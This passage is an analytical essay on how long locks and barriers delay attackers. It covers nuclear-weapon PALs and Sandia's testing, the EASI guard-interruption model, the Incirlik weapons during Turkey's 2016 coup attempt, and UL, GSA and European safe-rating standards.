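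Bellovin and Anderson also disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop, which makes it harder to infer the intended attacker when an estimate doesn't specify one. Bellovin wrote that the threat was the physical capture of weapons and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". Anderson wrote that a deranged American officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. Wiesner's memo does list that danger first, but he ordered his objectives by technical difficulty, so the order is weak evidence of which danger worried him most.

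Secrecy explains much of the vagueness, and Bellovin suggested a reason that fits the idea of bypass cost. The United States had offered PAL designs to other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, so it was evidently not hiding everything from them. A country with its own bombs gains little from learning how to detonate someone else's, but a group that cannot build a bomb would gain a great deal from anything that made a stolen one easier to use. For such a group, the missing knowledge may be the largest part of the bypass cost.

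### Attacking the locks to test them

Sandia tried to measure the strength of its locks by attacking them. Stevens described how one engineer, the "blackhat", would try to defeat what another, the "whitehat", had designed. Sandia's engineers expected this work to show the "degree of protection" a design gave, not just whether it was secure. This was difficult because use control had no performance specification. Weapons engineers normally design to a stated requirement and test against it, but nobody had defined the threats to use control or the appropriate responses to them. Taylor had noticed the same gap on his visit in 1962.

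An early test of a prototype switch showed that a single result can be misleading. Sandia gave the switch to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, whose staff tried for about two weeks to discover its code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the division that had produced the switch, was not satisfied with that finding and later discovered the code himself.

The failed attempt showed only that this team, with its knowledge and equipment, needed more than two weeks. It gave no lower limit for anyone else. If Sandia had stopped there, it could have recorded an impressive delay of "over two weeks against expert attackers", which would have been wrong for at least one expert in its own building. Kane's success also means that the guessing times in the table above are only upper limits, since they assume an attacker who has no better method than trying codes.

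This episode suggested to Stevens that deep knowledge of the technology might matter more in a tester than independence from the designers, which had seemed essential. Designers and testers even exchanged roles, and Wilkes, who had invented the switch, later attacked other designs. Sandia also worried that its staff were so specialized in nuclear weapons that they would overlook what an outsider might try. From July 1963 to November 1965, it paid the Stanford Research Institute and a young local company to help with the attacks.

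This history makes Stein and Feaver's claim more interesting, because Kane had the skills of a national laboratory. Years of failed attacks on category D and F weapons by laboratory staff with the drawings in front of them would be strong evidence for the claim, and considerably stronger than an analysis of the design. The public record does not show which of these the claim rests on.

### Disabling the weapon

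Armies have long tried to destroy guns they were about to lose, and by 1961 the American military had a manual for doing the same to nuclear weapons. Crews about to be overrun would destroy their weapons with external explosive charges. This required troops who were alive, had been warned and ordered to act, and were willing to obey. A few years later, Stevens watched drills at European sites and admired how quickly the soldiers worked, but afterwards he thought about the collateral damage that destroying many weapons at once would cause.

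A disabling system built into a weapon makes it unusable if someone tampers with it. Stein and Feaver traced the idea to scientists at Livermore, who in 1961 gave up trying to make an indestructible lock and worked on such a system instead. By 1964 they had shown that the approach worked, and Sandia had taken over the project. According to Stevens, by mid-1965 Sandia had finished advanced development, shelved the technology until a customer wanted it, and disbanded the team of attackers. Designers later built a perfected version into weapons with category D and F locks.

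The aim is to replace a delay of hours with a return to the factory. An attacker who sets off the mechanism still has the weapon and its fissile material, but he has to rebuild part of it before it can explode as designed. Let *B* be the time he needs for a bypass if the mechanism fails to stop him, *W* the time he needs to rebuild the weapon if it does stop him, and *q* the probability that it acts in time. He then reaches a nuclear explosion after

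- *B*, with probability 1 − *q*;
- about *W*, with probability *q*.

With invented values of four hours for *B*, one year for *W* and 99 per cent for *q*, the average delay is about 361 days. That average is a poor guide to the danger, because one attack in a hundred still succeeds in four hours, and the other 99 do not lessen the harm if that one happens in a city. If a response takes more than four hours but less than a year, there is a one per cent chance that the attack succeeds first. Like a limit on wrong codes, disablement replaces most of the attacker's waiting time with a chance of failure.

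The weakness of the calculation is *q*, because no one could measure the 99 per cent in the example once and then rely on it against every attacker. Engineers can test how often a mechanism works when they trigger it, but an intelligent attacker will look for the approach it handles worst. Bellovin saw a related problem in the design he thought most likely for category F. The design was simple, so it relied heavily on the protective barrier. Anyone who could get through the barrier without setting off the mechanism would also have defeated most of the weapon's other protections.

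*W* also depends on who is attacking. A criminal gang might never manage the repair, while a state's weapons laboratory could make a new weapon from the captured material. Stein and Feaver claim that a laboratory-trained attacker would be "unable" to cause a detonation. This only makes sense if it excludes such rebuilding, in which case "unable" means a delay of months or years.

The engineers who developed disablement described it in terms of delay, even though its purpose is to make the weapon useless rather than slow to open. Stevens defined command disablement as ways of making parts of a weapon inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". This definition allows for different degrees of damage, because a part that a trained crew can replace from stock causes a shorter delay than one that only a factory can restore. An older US Department of Energy order included both kinds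 of protection, requiring measures to "minimize the possibility of or delay unauthorized nuclear detonation".

Disablement seems to extend the standard. The delay must still be longer than the response, but a longer delay makes slower responses possible. If a lock takes four hours to bypass, guards have to reach the thief within that time, whereas a disabled weapon that takes months to rebuild gives investigators time to find it in another country. Disablement was the first realistic answer to seizure by force, a danger that Wiesner had admitted the 1962 locks could not counter.

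The drawback of a disabling system is that it might activate when nobody is attacking. The US Department of Defense's handbook requires a weapon to be highly reliable in the conditions of expected wartime use, and to survive ordinary storage and transport without becoming less reliable. A disabling system has to go through decades of handling, vibration and temperature changes without activating, but still activate at once when a careful thief tampers with the weapon. Making it more sensitive raises *q* but also makes false alarms more likely. This trade-off fits fairly well with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's argument in the early 1960s that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", although that was too sweeping as a general rule.

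Sandia kept use-control devices separate from safety devices because, as Stevens explained, the two have to open at different times. A safety device should keep the weapon safe until as late as possible, preferably after the crew has irrevocably committed it to a target. A use-control lock should open as soon as practical after proper authorization, so that the weapon is ready.

Isolated false alarms would probably be tolerable. If 5,000 weapons each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disabling themselves by mistake in a year (figures invented for illustration), the factory would receive an average of one extra weapon every two years. Bellovin noted that the protective barrier must also withstand an enemy who is trying to make the bombs fail. Such an enemy would look for a way to set off the disabling mechanism in many weapons at once. If he found one, the president could lose an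 entire class of weapons just as he ordered their use.

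## Guarded nuclear stores and the weapons in Turkey

A lock inside a nuclear weapon is one of several barriers, and the others are much easier for engineers to measure. They can time people climbing a test fence or guards responding to a call. Sandia developed a method that uses these times to calculate the probability that guards will reach an intruder before he finishes his task. The method explains much of the disagreement in 2016 about the American bombs in Turkey, although few of the people arguing used it.

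### Detection, delay and response

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon 2013), a set of Sandia training slides, divides the protection of a site into detection, delay and response. Detection takes longer than tripping a sensor, because someone has to check the alarm and decide whether an intruder or an animal caused it. Delay is the time the intruder spends getting through barriers and crossing open ground. Response means alerting the guards, getting them to the right place and stopping the intruder.

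Aragon describes this with two timelines. The intruder's runs from his first move until he has taken or sabotaged the target, while the defenders' starts only at the first alarm. They can interrupt him if their response takes less time than his remaining tasks, which is the condition *T* − *t* > *R* again. Aragon calls this the principle of timely detection. The "critical detection point" is the last place on a route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. A first alarm beyond that point can still alert them to a theft, but they will arrive too late to prevent it.

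Guards respond only once an alarm goes off, so a wall that takes ten minutes to break through gives them ten more minutes only if intruders trigger the alarm before they start breaking through. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), written for a workshop on sabotage of research reactors, lists "delay after detection" among its principles. It also states that fences are not significant barriers but help steer intruders onto predictable routes, where a sensor is more useful.

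The same slides recommend basing delay estimates on the tools and methods of the attacker a site is supposed to withstand, which specialists call the design basis threat. Analysts then use manufacturers' data, advice from soldiers and police, timed rehearsals and tests on real barriers. *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* (2013), a Sandia paper, criticized the usual practice of adding up task times with little regard for uncertainty, or for how stress and a long series of tasks slow people down. Analysts also tended to assume an unrealistically capable attacker, which made the total "highly conservative" and the resulting defences expensive. That complaint is reasonable for most buildings, but overestimating the attacker seems easier to justify for a store of nuclear weapons.

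### The chance of interruption on a single path

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, described a version of the calculation simple enough for a pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For one intruder on one route with one sensor,

*P*(interruption) = *P*(detection) × *P*(communication) × *P*(*D* > *R*),

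where *P*(communication) is the chance that the alarm gets through to the guards, *D* is the delay remaining after detection and *R* is the response time. The model treats *D* and *R* as independent and normally distributed. Each has an average *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely the times vary from one attempt to another. Then

*P*(*D* > *R*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>D</sub> − *μ*<sub>R</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>D</sub>² + *σ*<sub>R</sub>²)),

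where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

At a hypothetical site, the chance of detection is 0.9 and the chance of communication is 0.95. The remaining delay averages 300 seconds with a standard deviation of 90, and the response averages 200 seconds with a standard deviation of 60. The guards therefore have 100 seconds to spare on average, and the combined standard deviation is √(90² + 60²), or about 108 seconds. Dividing 100 by 108 gives about 0.92, and Φ(0.92) is about 0.82. Multiplying this by 0.9 and 0.95 gives a chance of interruption of about 0.70.

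On average the guards arrive in time, but in nearly one alarm out of five they arrive too late, because sometimes the intruder is quick or the guards are slow. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the system at a time.

| Change to the invented site | Chance that delay exceeds response | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Delay and its standard deviation halved | 0.25 | 0.22 |
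| Delay and its standard deviation doubled | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Response and its standard deviation halved | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Detection raised from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Doubling the delay improves the result exactly as much as halving the response time. Neither change can raise it above 0.855, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of communication. The guards would still be unaware of about one attack in seven, however strong the vault was.

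With several sensors, the calculation includes the chance that a later one detects an intruder whom the earlier ones missed. In an example by Bennett and Sasser, a saboteur needs an average of 10.6 minutes to get from the fence to his target, and the guards need four minutes to respond. A camera has a 30 per cent chance of spotting him in the open, with 7.6 minutes left. Alarms on two doors are 97 per cent likely to detect him, but the outer one goes off with 3.6 minutes left. The guards' chance of interrupting him is 0.35, of which the camera contributes 0.27. Raising the camera's detection rate to 80 per cent would increase the total to 0.75. Halving the response time instead would increase it to 0.91, because the outer door's alarm would then usually go off early enough.

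A classroom exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) illustrates the same point using delay. Guards initially have a 0.54 chance of interrupting a sabotage attack on plutonium. Cutting their response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises this to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay beside the plutonium raises it to 0.99. Adding another sensor on the inner fence after that leaves the chance at 0.99, to two decimal places.

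Each EASI result covers a single path. An intelligent intruder will look for the site's weakest one, so a good score on one route is little evidence that the others are secure. EASI also estimates the chance of interrupting the intruder, not of defeating him. Bennett and Sasser assumed a response force strong enough at least to hold him up until reinforcements came. Analysts estimate the chance of winning the fight separately and multiply the chance of interruption by it. Aragon described the chance of winning as very difficult to measure.

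The assumption that delay and response are independent also matters in a political crisis. Ordinarily, the time a thief needs to cut through a door is unrelated to how quickly guards arrive. But a coup can cut the power, block the roads and turn some of the guards into attackers on the same night, so all the terms of the equation get worse together.

### The stored weapon standard

The calculation gives a probability but cannot determine what probability is good enough. For plutonium and other material that could be made into a bomb, American officials set the goal of guarding it as strictly as stored nuclear weapons. *U.S. Standards for Protecting Weapons-Usable Fissile Material Compared to International Standards* (Bunn 1998) reported that a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended this "stored weapons standard" and that the Department of Energy accepted it in 1997. The standard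 includes guards trained against a design basis threat, with periodic exercises comparable to war games. The International Atomic Energy Agency later strengthened its own recommendations, but Bunn (2000) found that they were not binding and still fell well short of the American goal.

The standard contains no minimum delay in minutes. It defines protection by comparison with how weapons are actually guarded, which has varied. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, judged that a small group of terrorists could easily have stolen American battlefield weapons from sites in Germany in the mid-1970s. Senator Sam Nunn visited a NATO nuclear base in those years and found demoralized guards who told stories of regular drinking and drug use. The equation for interruption has no separate term for drunkenness among guards, but it would affect most of the existing terms.

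### Greece and Turkey in 1974

The Sandia method is based on the assumption that the guards and the host state are on the same side. In July 1974 this became doubtful in both Greece and Turkey. Officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the two NATO members, which both hosted American nuclear weapons, came close to a general war.

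According to Thomas Reed's memoirs, the secretary of defense discovered during an armed quarrel between two NATO allies that many battlefield weapons had no PAL. Reed did not name the allies, but he almost certainly meant Greece and Turkey. He added that some of their commanders wanted the weapons. The Pentagon took about two more years to finish fitting the locks.

For a weapon with no PAL, the delay after the custodians lost control would have been the time a crew needed to move it, prepare it and load it onto an aircraft. Even a simple 1962 lock would have helped against a local commander acting on his own, because his superiors in Athens or Ankara had their own reasons to stop him and could reach him by telephone, which would have made the host government part of the response force. If the government had ordered the seizure, American reinforcements would have had to enter the territory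 of the state they were confronting.

The attacker also had limited time, because the main fighting on Cyprus came in two bursts that each lasted only days. A bomb that became usable a month later would not have helped in either. A lock that holds until the fighting ends can therefore defeat the purpose of a wartime seizure, even if nobody recovers the weapon. But this protection is limited, because a government that still held the bomb could use it in a later war.

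During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had not yet received their locks. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. This cruder solution let the Americans on the spot respond almost immediately, provided they were still free to carry out the order.

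### Incirlik in July 2016

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Unofficial reports put about 50 American B61 bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf 2016), a briefing for Congress, said the bombs were fitted with PALs and kept in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, behind a perimeter guarded by American forces. The surrounding base was Turkish. *Turkey's Nukes* (Marshall) reports that mutinous troops used one of the base's tanker aircraft to refuel the F-16s that threatened Ankara and Istanbul. After the coup failed, the authorities arrested the base's commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and nine other Turkish officers.

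Young (2016), in *Turkey Wrap*, collected the reports of what followed. Local authorities blocked movement on and off the base and cut its electricity for five full days. The Americans ran their facilities on generators and went to their highest state of alert. For a time, their aircraft could neither take off nor land. There was no report of anyone trying to reach the bombs.

Outer security had looked weak before the coup. Lewis (2016), in *America's Nukes Aren't Safe in Turkey Anymore*, recalled that in April two members of a right-wing group had tried to throw a sack over an American airman's head, about a kilometre from the weapons perimeter. The inner defences had improved, however, because in 2015 the United States built a double fence with lights, cameras and intrusion sensors. Satellite images showed that it enclosed 21 of the 25 shelters originally built with vaults, according to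 the Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent*.

The days after the coup may have been an unusually bad time for ordinary thieves to attack. The Americans were expecting trouble, so they were probably more likely to detect an intrusion, and the nearest guards would probably have responded faster. The cameras and sensors depended on the generators alone, but the generators worked. The defences were much weaker against an attack by Turkish forces, who already controlled the roads, the runway and the power supply. Any American force sent to relieve the garrison would have needed a way past them. The locks and vaults had not changed in the past week, but the response time for an attack by Turkish forces had gone from minutes to a length nobody could state with confidence.

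### A few hours, or weeks and months

Two days after the coup, the journalist Eric Schlosser published *The H-Bombs in Turkey* in The New Yorker. He had written a book about nuclear accidents and knew the history of PALs well. Marshall quoted his estimate that with "a few hours and the right tools and training" a person could open a NATO storage vault, remove a weapon and bypass its lock.

This delay figure is fairly complete. It specifies an end point, the bypass of the lock, and includes the time needed to get through the vault as well as the PAL. It also assumes that the attacker has suitable tools and training, but the word "right" doesn't specify how much he knows. If he has the kind of knowledge the lock's designers had, a few hours is a poor guide to how long anyone else would need. The sentence also assumes that no one interrupts him, and it doesn't name a category of PAL or cite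 any test as evidence.

Cheryl Rofer, who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory for 35 years, reached a much more confident conclusion in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?* (Rofer, 2016). In her scenario, plotters or terrorists would have to fight their way to the vaults against guards with orders to shoot to kill, then move a bomb heavy enough to need two or three people or a trolley. If they still got one off the base, she thought they might defeat the PAL "within weeks or months", but well-equipped pursuers would be after them the whole time. She did not expect them to defeat it during the pursuit "without special knowledge".

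Rofer was an expert in plutonium storage and environmental clean-up, but said she had no special knowledge of Incirlik. She referred readers to Bellovin's speculations about the lock. So her estimate, like Schlosser's, is an informed judgement that outsiders cannot check.

| Author | Estimate | Assumed attacker | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlosser, quoted by Marshall | "A few hours" for vault, removal and PAL | Has the right tools and training | None mentioned |
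| Rofer | Perhaps "weeks or months" for the PAL | Plotters or terrorists, apparently without special knowledge | Armed guards, then pursuit |
| Woolf, reporting others' speculation | "Eventually"; no figure | Determined, perhaps with inside help | American and NATO forces trying to recover the weapon |

The estimates of four hours and four weeks differ by a factor of 168, but they apply to different attackers. Both could be right, since a trained specialist working undisturbed might need hours for a job that would take amateurs on the run months. Schlosser's claim conflicts more directly with the 1987 view that even a laboratory-trained attacker with drawings could not detonate a category D or F weapon. Either that view was too confident, or the bypass he had in mind stopped short of a detonation, or he meant an older type of lock. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation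 is correct.

Other writers soon repeated Schlosser's point without adding evidence, which made it look better supported than it was. Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'* said that the locks were decades old and "can be circumvented", and then quoted The New Yorker. The National Interest's *America Keeps Lethal Nukes All Over Europe for No Good Reason* (2016) credited Schlosser with saying that people with the right skills can bypass PALs, but left out the few hours he said it would take.

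Official statements were of little help. The Pentagon's spokesman, Peter Cook, said that a protracted disruption might require adjustments. James Stavridis, a former supreme commander of NATO, called the situation very dangerous if the bombs were there, without confirming that they were. Woolf, who came closest to an official assessment, wrote that most experts considered the bombs generally secure, and that their storage and use-control features were "designed to delay unauthorized intrusion, access, and use" while security forces restored control. This assumes that the security forces are able to act. Some people with long experience were more worried. *In wake of Turkish coup attempt, concerns rise over tactical nukes* (Christenson, 2016) reported the concerns of Eugene Habiger, a retired general who had once commanded all American strategic nuclear weapons.

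A 2010 incident in Belgium gives some evidence of how long an intruder could work undisturbed. Peace activists climbed one fence at the Kleine Brogel air base, cut through another and walked into a hardened shelter that contained weapon vaults. By Schlosser's account, they put stickers on the walls and wandered around for an hour before a soldier with an unloaded rifle confronted them. Rofer wrote that demonstrators had never come close to the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with this account unless "close" means inside a vault. Opening a vault would presumably have set off other alarms. Still, if guards can take an hour to confront people who are making little effort to hide, a defence that depends on interrupting an attack within a few hours has less margin than it appears.

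Schlosser also warned that an attacker could use explosives to destroy a weapon in its vault and contaminate the surroundings. This would take far less time than bypassing the weapon's use controls, so guards would have to stop the attacker before he reached the shelter.

### When the host controls the ground

Rofer did not consider the possibility that Turkish government forces might overrun the weapons area, partly because of classification and partly because she did not know enough about the base. Such an attack is the hardest case for any lock, and Wiesner had said the 1962 devices could not protect against it.

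The Sandia equation still gives a rough idea of how long such a lock would have to hold. Detection and communication are no longer in doubt, because Washington would know within minutes that an ally had attacked its garrison. The outcome then depends on whether rescuers arrive before the lock is bypassed. Suppose the delay and response times both vary as in the invented example, with a standard deviation equal to 30 per cent of the average. The average delay must then be about 2.2 times the average response time to give the rescuers a 95 per cent chance of arriving first.

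| Average time until rescue | Average delay needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 6 hours | 13 hours |
| 3 days | 6½ days |
| 2 weeks | 1 month |

A lock that takes four hours to bypass meets this test only if help comes within about an hour and fifty minutes. A military operation against a host state could take days to assemble after the president decided on it. A lock that takes a month to bypass would allow about two weeks for diplomacy, threats or a rescue.

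The garrison's resistance also counts toward the total delay, since attackers can't work on the bombs until it ends. If American troops held out for a day and the attackers then bypassed the lock in four hours, the lock would supply only a seventh of the delay. If the lock lasted a month, it would supply nearly all of the delay, and the troops' best contribution might be to disable the weapons before surrendering, if those weapons had the equipment. That decision would be hard to make after a failed coup, when an armed column at the gate might have come to steal the bombs or only to arrest mutineers.

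These figures should not be taken too literally. Bennett and Sasser justified the normal distribution by treating an intrusion as the sum of many separate tasks, whose variations tend to average out. That describes climbing fences and crossing open ground well enough, but bypassing a PAL may depend on a single discovery, which one engineer makes on the first afternoon and another never makes. The average delay would then be a poor guide to the risk, as the National Security Agency's failure and John Kane's success with the same switch suggest. To plan for an attempt by a host government, analysts would have to estimate how quickly its best engineer might succeed with captured documents and several dozen bombs to study.

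A government that wanted a usable weapon would also have to deliver it. Woolf wrote that Turkey did not maintain nuclear-capable aircraft. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Air Force told Congress in 2010 that Turkish F-16s carried out the country's nuclear mission. If any of those aircraft could still carry the bombs, delivery would have been a small obstacle. Marshall imagined officers seizing the bombs as a bargaining chip. They would not need a working weapon, so the vault would matter more than the PAL. A strong PAL would still make the bombs less useful for bargaining, since Washington could negotiate more calmly if it believed it had months before the officers could use them.

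Removing the weapons before a crisis avoids the race. Young quoted Lewis's argument that the United States could take the bombs home at once, as it had taken its weapons out of Greece in 2001. Kori Schake, a defence scholar, replied that the bombs in Turkey still served political and military purposes. Woolf added that moving them to another ally would need that country's consent and might make Turkey doubt the American commitment to its defence. Waiting until a crisis has begun makes removal more dangerous. Sokolski and Tertrais recounted that, as the Soviet Union broke up, there was gunfire when a crowd tried to rush an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons to safety. At Incirlik in July 2016, American aircraft could not take off until the Turkish authorities allowed it.

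## Safes, vaults and combination locks rated in minutes and hours

Sandia's equation requires a delay time for every barrier on the intruder's route. For many commercial safes, that time is part of the product's rating. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product-testing organization, has a team attack a sample with a permitted set of tools and times the attack. If the sample holds out long enough, the manufacturer can sell the model with a label that gives the number of minutes.

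UL counts only net working time, the time during which tools are being used on the safe. According to *Overview of Locking Systems*, a Sandia handbook for the Department of Energy (Gee, Scott and colleagues, 1993), this excludes time spent setting up equipment or dealing with a tool that fails. A 15-minute test can therefore take much longer than 15 minutes from start to finish.

### Safes and vault doors

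UL 687, the *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) published by UL's standards body, ULSE, has ten classes, most of them named after the attack tools and the test time in minutes. TL stands for tools, TR adds a cutting torch and TX adds explosives. The ending "X6" means testers may attack all six sides instead of only the door and front face. The tool lists in this table come from Gee and colleagues (1993).

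| Class | Net working time | Surfaces attacked | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | 15 minutes | Door and front face | Common hand tools, portable electric tools, carbide drills, drill rigs that apply pressure |
| Deposit safe | 15 minutes | Door and front face | As TL-15, plus attempts to get deposits out through the slot |
| TL-30 | 30 minutes | Door and front face | As TL-15, plus abrasive cutting wheels and power saws |
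| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | 15 or 30 minutes | All six sides | As TL-30 |
| TRTL-30 | 30 minutes | Door and front face | As TL-30, plus a gas cutting torch |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | 15, 30 or 60 minutes | All six sides | As TRTL-30 |
| TXTL-60X6 | 60 minutes | All six sides | As TRTL-30, plus nitroglycerine and other high explosives |

According to a retailer's guide, Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a hole of six square inches (about 39 square centimetres) through the door or front face. American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, a manufacturer's account of the process, says that two people carry out every TL test.

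A TL-30 label thus specifies most of what a delay figure needs: the size of the team, its tools, the end point and the time. It leaves out how well the testers know the design, which ULSE's list of classes does not mention. It also gives no figure for the back and sides, so a buyer who leaves a TL-30 safe in the open is relying on surfaces that the testers did not have to attack. The 30 minutes are a minimum, so a safe that would have been breached after 31 minutes gets the same label as one that would have lasted all day.

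Home gun safes fall under a separate, weaker standard. The basic rating is based on five minutes of net working time, according to Security Safe Store. American Security Safes describes a higher level at which two testers have ten minutes.

UL (2004) also uses net working time in UL 608, its standard for vault doors and prefabricated vault panels. Class M requires 15 minutes, Class 1 half an hour, Class 2 an hour and Class 3 two hours. The standard permits mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches in any combination. It does not cover explosives or the thermal lance, a burning metal pipe that cuts at very high temperature, so even a Class 3 door has no rated delay against a crew that brings either one.

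*Modular Vaults and Doors*, a page by the manufacturer Vault Structures, describes a vault test in which three people try to make an opening of 96 square inches, large enough for a person to climb through. This is 16 times the area that counts as failure for a TL-30 safe. A Class 1 vault panel and a TL-30 safe are both rated at 30 minutes, but the vault testers have an extra person and a torch, and must make the larger opening. The two ratings therefore cannot be compared directly, even though the same organization issues both in the same unit.

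### Combination locks

Underwriters Laboratories' *Combination Locks* (2006), or UL 768, covers attempts to open a lock without breaking anything. A Group 1 lock must resist 20 man-hours of expert manipulation, which means working out the combination by sight, touch or hearing. A Group 1R lock must also resist attempts to read the combination with X-rays or similar radiation. A Group 2 lock needs only moderate resistance. Lockwiki's *UL 768* notes that none of the groups includes a test against force. The 20 man-hour requirement still applies, according to the DoD Lock Program, the Pentagon's advisory service on locks and containers.

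UL in effect has separate standards for guessing and bypass. UL 768 measures the time needed to find the code, *G*, while UL 687 and UL 608 mostly measure the time needed to get around the lock, *B*. A TL-15 safe with a Group 1 lock is rated at 20 hours for *G* and 15 minutes for *B*, so its owner can count on only 15 minutes against a burglar who doesn't mind making noise. The Group 1 lock is still worth having against someone who wants to get in without leaving a trace.

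The 20 hours are also a more useful figure than the number of combinations. Gee and colleagues reported that UL 768 required at least a million combinations, but a three-wheel Group 1 lock could open with each number off by one mark in either direction. With three acceptable positions per wheel, 27 settings open the lock, and each try has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of success. Assuming 30 seconds per try, 37,000 tries would take about 13 days. UL requires only 20 hours of resistance to an expert, presumably because an expert such as John Kane at Sandia has better methods than trying every number.

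### Forced, covert and surreptitious entry

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys equipment for American government agencies, approves the cabinets and vault doors that hold classified papers. Its specifications set separate resistance times for three kinds of entry. Forced entry leaves obvious damage. Covert entry, as Gee and colleagues define it, leaves evidence that an ordinary user would miss but a qualified inspector would find. Surreptitious entry leaves no evidence that an inspector would notice.

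The figures below come from DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* and from its page on vault doors.

| Type | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 cabinet, Class 5-V vault door | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Class 5-A armory door | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | No requirement listed |
| Class 5-W weapons cabinet | 10 minutes | No requirement | No requirement |
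| Class 6 cabinet | No requirement | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Class 7 cabinet, no longer made | No requirement | 15 minutes | 20 hours |

The government requires a Class 6 cabinet to resist secret entry for 20 hours but sets no minimum time for forced entry. This is because an owner who finds a cabinet of codes or war plans smashed open knows at once to change them, while one who doesn't know they were copied will keep using plans the enemy has read. A missing rifle is equally dangerous however the thief got it, so the weapons cabinet only has to resist forced entry. Sandia's engineers reasoned similarly in 1961 when they asked that any entry into a nuclear weapon leave evidence.

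The table on the DoD Lock Program's page gives times in minutes and hours, but GSA's specification for vault doors, *Door, Vault, Security*, uses man-minutes and man-hours. Two people working together use up ten man-minutes in five minutes, so guards who planned their response around ten minutes might arrive after the door had been opened.

A delay rating also depends on which tools the testers may use. According to Gee and colleagues, in 1993 testers trying to force a Class 5 vault door could use only unpowered tools, so its ten-minute rating for forced entry did not cover attacks with power tools. For covert entry they could use commercial power tools, and for surreptitious entry almost anything that weighed no more than 150 pounds (68 kilograms) in total. A stronger door, Class 8, had to hold for 15 man-minutes against a "knowledgeable, two-person adversary team" with power tools and a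 gas torch. The improvement from Class 5 to Class 8 was therefore larger than the increase from ten to 15 suggests.

### The European score

European testers also time their attacks, but they convert the result into a score. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition of the European standard, EN 1143-1, which covers safes, cash-machine safes and strongrooms. The formula is

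score = (working time in minutes × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the basic values of all tools used.

The result is in resistance units. The coefficient represents noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes detection more likely. It is 5 units per minute for the lightest tools (category A), 7.5, 10 and 15 for categories B, C and D, and 35 for the heaviest (category S), which testers may use only on strongrooms and their doors. Each tool also has a fixed basic value, which represents the trouble of getting it, carrying it to the site and working it there, and the knowledge and experience needed to use it well. The basic value is therefore a rough allowance for bypass cost.

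In an invented example, testers attack the same safe in two ways. The first attack takes six minutes with a category C electric drill, which has a basic value of 25, plus 11 for its rig and 3 for one bit. The second takes 12 minutes with a small category A hand saw, which has a basic value of 0, plus 1 for one blade.

| | Electric drill | Hand saw |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
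| Highest tool coefficient | 10 | 5 |
| Time multiplied by coefficient | 60 | 60 |
| Sum of basic values | 39 | 1 |
| Score | 99 | 61 |

The hand saw is the greater danger under the European score because a burglar can hide it under a coat and use it without being heard next door, although the drill is twice as fast and would be the greater danger if only time counted. The lowest score decides the grade. For the smaller of the two openings testers must make, Grade II requires 50 units and Grade III requires 80. The drill alone would have left this safe in Grade III, but the saw puts it in Grade II.

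"Partial access" means an opening large enough for a rigid block about 12 centimetres across. "Complete access" means a hole about 35 centimetres across or an open door, and its threshold is higher in every grade from I upwards. Grade IV, for instance, requires 120 units for partial access and 180 for complete access.

The score is hard to use for planning a guard force because it no longer contains a time. An attack that scores 180 units could take 36 minutes with category A hand tools that have no basic value, or about nine minutes with a category D cutting torch whose basic value is 42. A site designer can't tell from the grade alone how quickly guards must arrive, and would need the test record, which lists the operating times separately.

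Oddly, the formula applies the highest coefficient to the whole working time, so one minute with a category C tool doubles the weight of every minute spent with category A tools in the same attack. A burglar who made noise for one minute out of ten would surely be less likely to be heard than one who made it for all ten. The coefficients seem to reflect a committee's judgement about detection rather than measured detection rates.

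The standard specifies what the testers know more clearly than the American labels do. The manufacturer must supply drawings that show cross-sections, the layout of the locks and bolts, and the position of any specially protected areas. The testers study the drawings and the sample, may make exploratory attacks, and then choose the tools and plan they expect to produce the lowest score. Only two people may work on the safe at once. Stein and Feaver imagined a fairly similar attacker for nuclear locks, who also had the drawings.

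The standard also sets rules for timing. The clock starts when a tool touches the safe and stops when contact ends, though short breaks that the testers cannot avoid still count. For heavy two-handed hammering, the timekeeper converts the number of blows into minutes instead of using the stopwatch, presumably to reduce the effect of a tester's strength on the result. The standard acknowledges that results and their repeatability still depend on the team's skill, and it recommends that laboratories hold formal accreditation and take part in joint tests.

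### Why a real burglary takes more or less time

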